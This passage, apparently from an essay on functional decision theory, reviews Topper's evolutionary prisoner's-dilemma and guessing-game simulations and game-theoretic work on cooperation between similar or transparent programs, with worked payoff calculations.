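Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, applies this reasoning to real elections. He argues that if an FDT agent stays at home, the people most likely to do the same are those most like her, which is disastrous if they share her views. But people can share her views without reasoning as she does, and her opponents may decide whether to vote in the same way she does, so she needs to know who reasons like her about voting and which side they are on. If ten opponents share Fiona's function for deciding whether to turn out, their votes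 cancel those of her coalition, and she pays $10 without affecting the result.

### Topper's evolving populations

Topper represents a partial correlation between two decision functions as a probability that their outputs match. In his prisoner's dilemma, both players get 7 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. If an FDT agent's opponent matches her 80% of the time, her options are worth

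cooperate: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8

defect: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2.

She cooperates, and would at any match rate above 75%. If the opponent's choice instead follows hers with probability *q* and is otherwise independent, she should cooperate when *q* is above one half. This is a much stronger link than Newcomb's problem requires, because the gain from mutual cooperation is no greater than the loss from cooperating alone.

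In his simulation, agents are instead uncertain about their opponent's type. The simulation starts with 10,000 agents, divided equally between FDT agents, unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors, who stand in for CDT agents. Before playing, each agent receives a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent combines this signal with how common each type is, and assumes that any FDT opponent who received the same signal will make the same choice. At first, she cooperates only when the signal identifies her opponent as another FDT agent.

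Each generation plays 100 rounds in random pairs. Topper then copies 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, removes 1%, favouring low earners, and randomly reassigns the type of 0.1%. In the first generation, FDT agents earn 6.8 on average, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. With these payoffs, FDT comes to dominate when the signal is at least about 65% accurate. At 60% or below, FDT agents always defect and spread no faster than CDT agents. FDT also takes over from a small minority, but only when random changes of type allow it to grow. Without them, the proportions stay at about nine to one.

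This is good evidence that agents who recognise and cooperate with their own kind can spread. It is weaker evidence for FDT's intervention point, because agents that simply cooperated whenever they saw the "FDT" signal would do just as well while the signals stayed reliable. Topper also assumes that the simulated FDT agents share a function, so they don't have to discover any logical links. They are exact copies with imperfect information about each other, so the simulation doesn't test functions that are only 80% alike.

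The results also depend on agents not faking their signals. Suppose a new type sent the same signals as an FDT agent but always defected. In a population of FDT agents who cooperate on that signal, it would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 a round, while the FDT agents would earn 6.7 from each other. The impostors would spread at first, until FDT agents took them into account and stopped trusting the signal. Topper concludes that FDT can't be invaded, but his simulation doesn't include this type.

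Topper also ran a guessing game in which players try to name two-thirds of the average guess between 0 and 100. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. The population eventually settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper's CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average, and he acknowledges that this makes them rather shallow. A CDT agent can predict what similar agents will guess without thinking that her own guess affects theirs. In a large population she would then guess almost the same number as an FDT agent, so this game is little evidence against CDT.

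### Cooperation between similar programs

Game theorists have studied resemblance without assuming FDT. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each of two players submits a policy to play the prisoner's dilemma for her. Each policy receives only a number measuring how different the two policies are. In the paper's main example, cooperating gives the other player $3, while defecting gives the defector $1. Each policy cooperates if the number it receives is at or below its threshold. That number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

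If both players choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate and each player gets $3. Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9 to defect more often. Her policy now cooperates 80% of the time, but the gap of 0.1 between the thresholds also makes her opponent's policy cooperate only 90% of the time. She gets 0.9 × $3 + 0.2 × $1 = $2.90, which is less than the original $3. Neither player can gain by changing her threshold alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. If cooperation were worth only $1.50 to the other player, the same change would raise her payoff from $1.50 to $1.55, and the pair would no longer be an equilibrium.

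Similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. Two policies that always defect are also similar and also form an equilibrium. When the researchers trained two randomly initialised policies against each other, the policies generally learned to defect. Training them first to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents led to partly cooperative results.

The measure of difference also strongly affects which outcomes are possible in equilibrium. The paper proves that, with a suitable measure, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could get against an opponent trying to minimize her payoff, including outcomes in which one player cooperates more than the other. With some natural restrictions on the measure, the best equilibrium in a symmetric game of this kind is unique and treats both players equally. These results make similarity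 precise once a measure is chosen, but FDT would still need a reason to prefer one measure to another.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, vary how much programs know about each other. Some programs cooperate only with an exact copy of their own code, so even a trivial difference leads to defection. FairBot tolerates such differences but has to read the other program. Duclaux and colleagues instead give each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. This distribution can range from identifying the opponent exactly to being the same whatever program the opponent submits, which in effect returns the players to the ordinary game. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation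 in a model where strategies that earn more become more common.

Carl could accept all of this. If he submits a cooperative program, his choice changes the information the other program receives, so he may have a causal reason to cooperate. The game theorists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass similarly study "translucent" players, who believe that if they switch strategies, their opponents may notice and respond. Fiona's reason for cooperating with her twin doesn't require the twin to receive any information about her choice.
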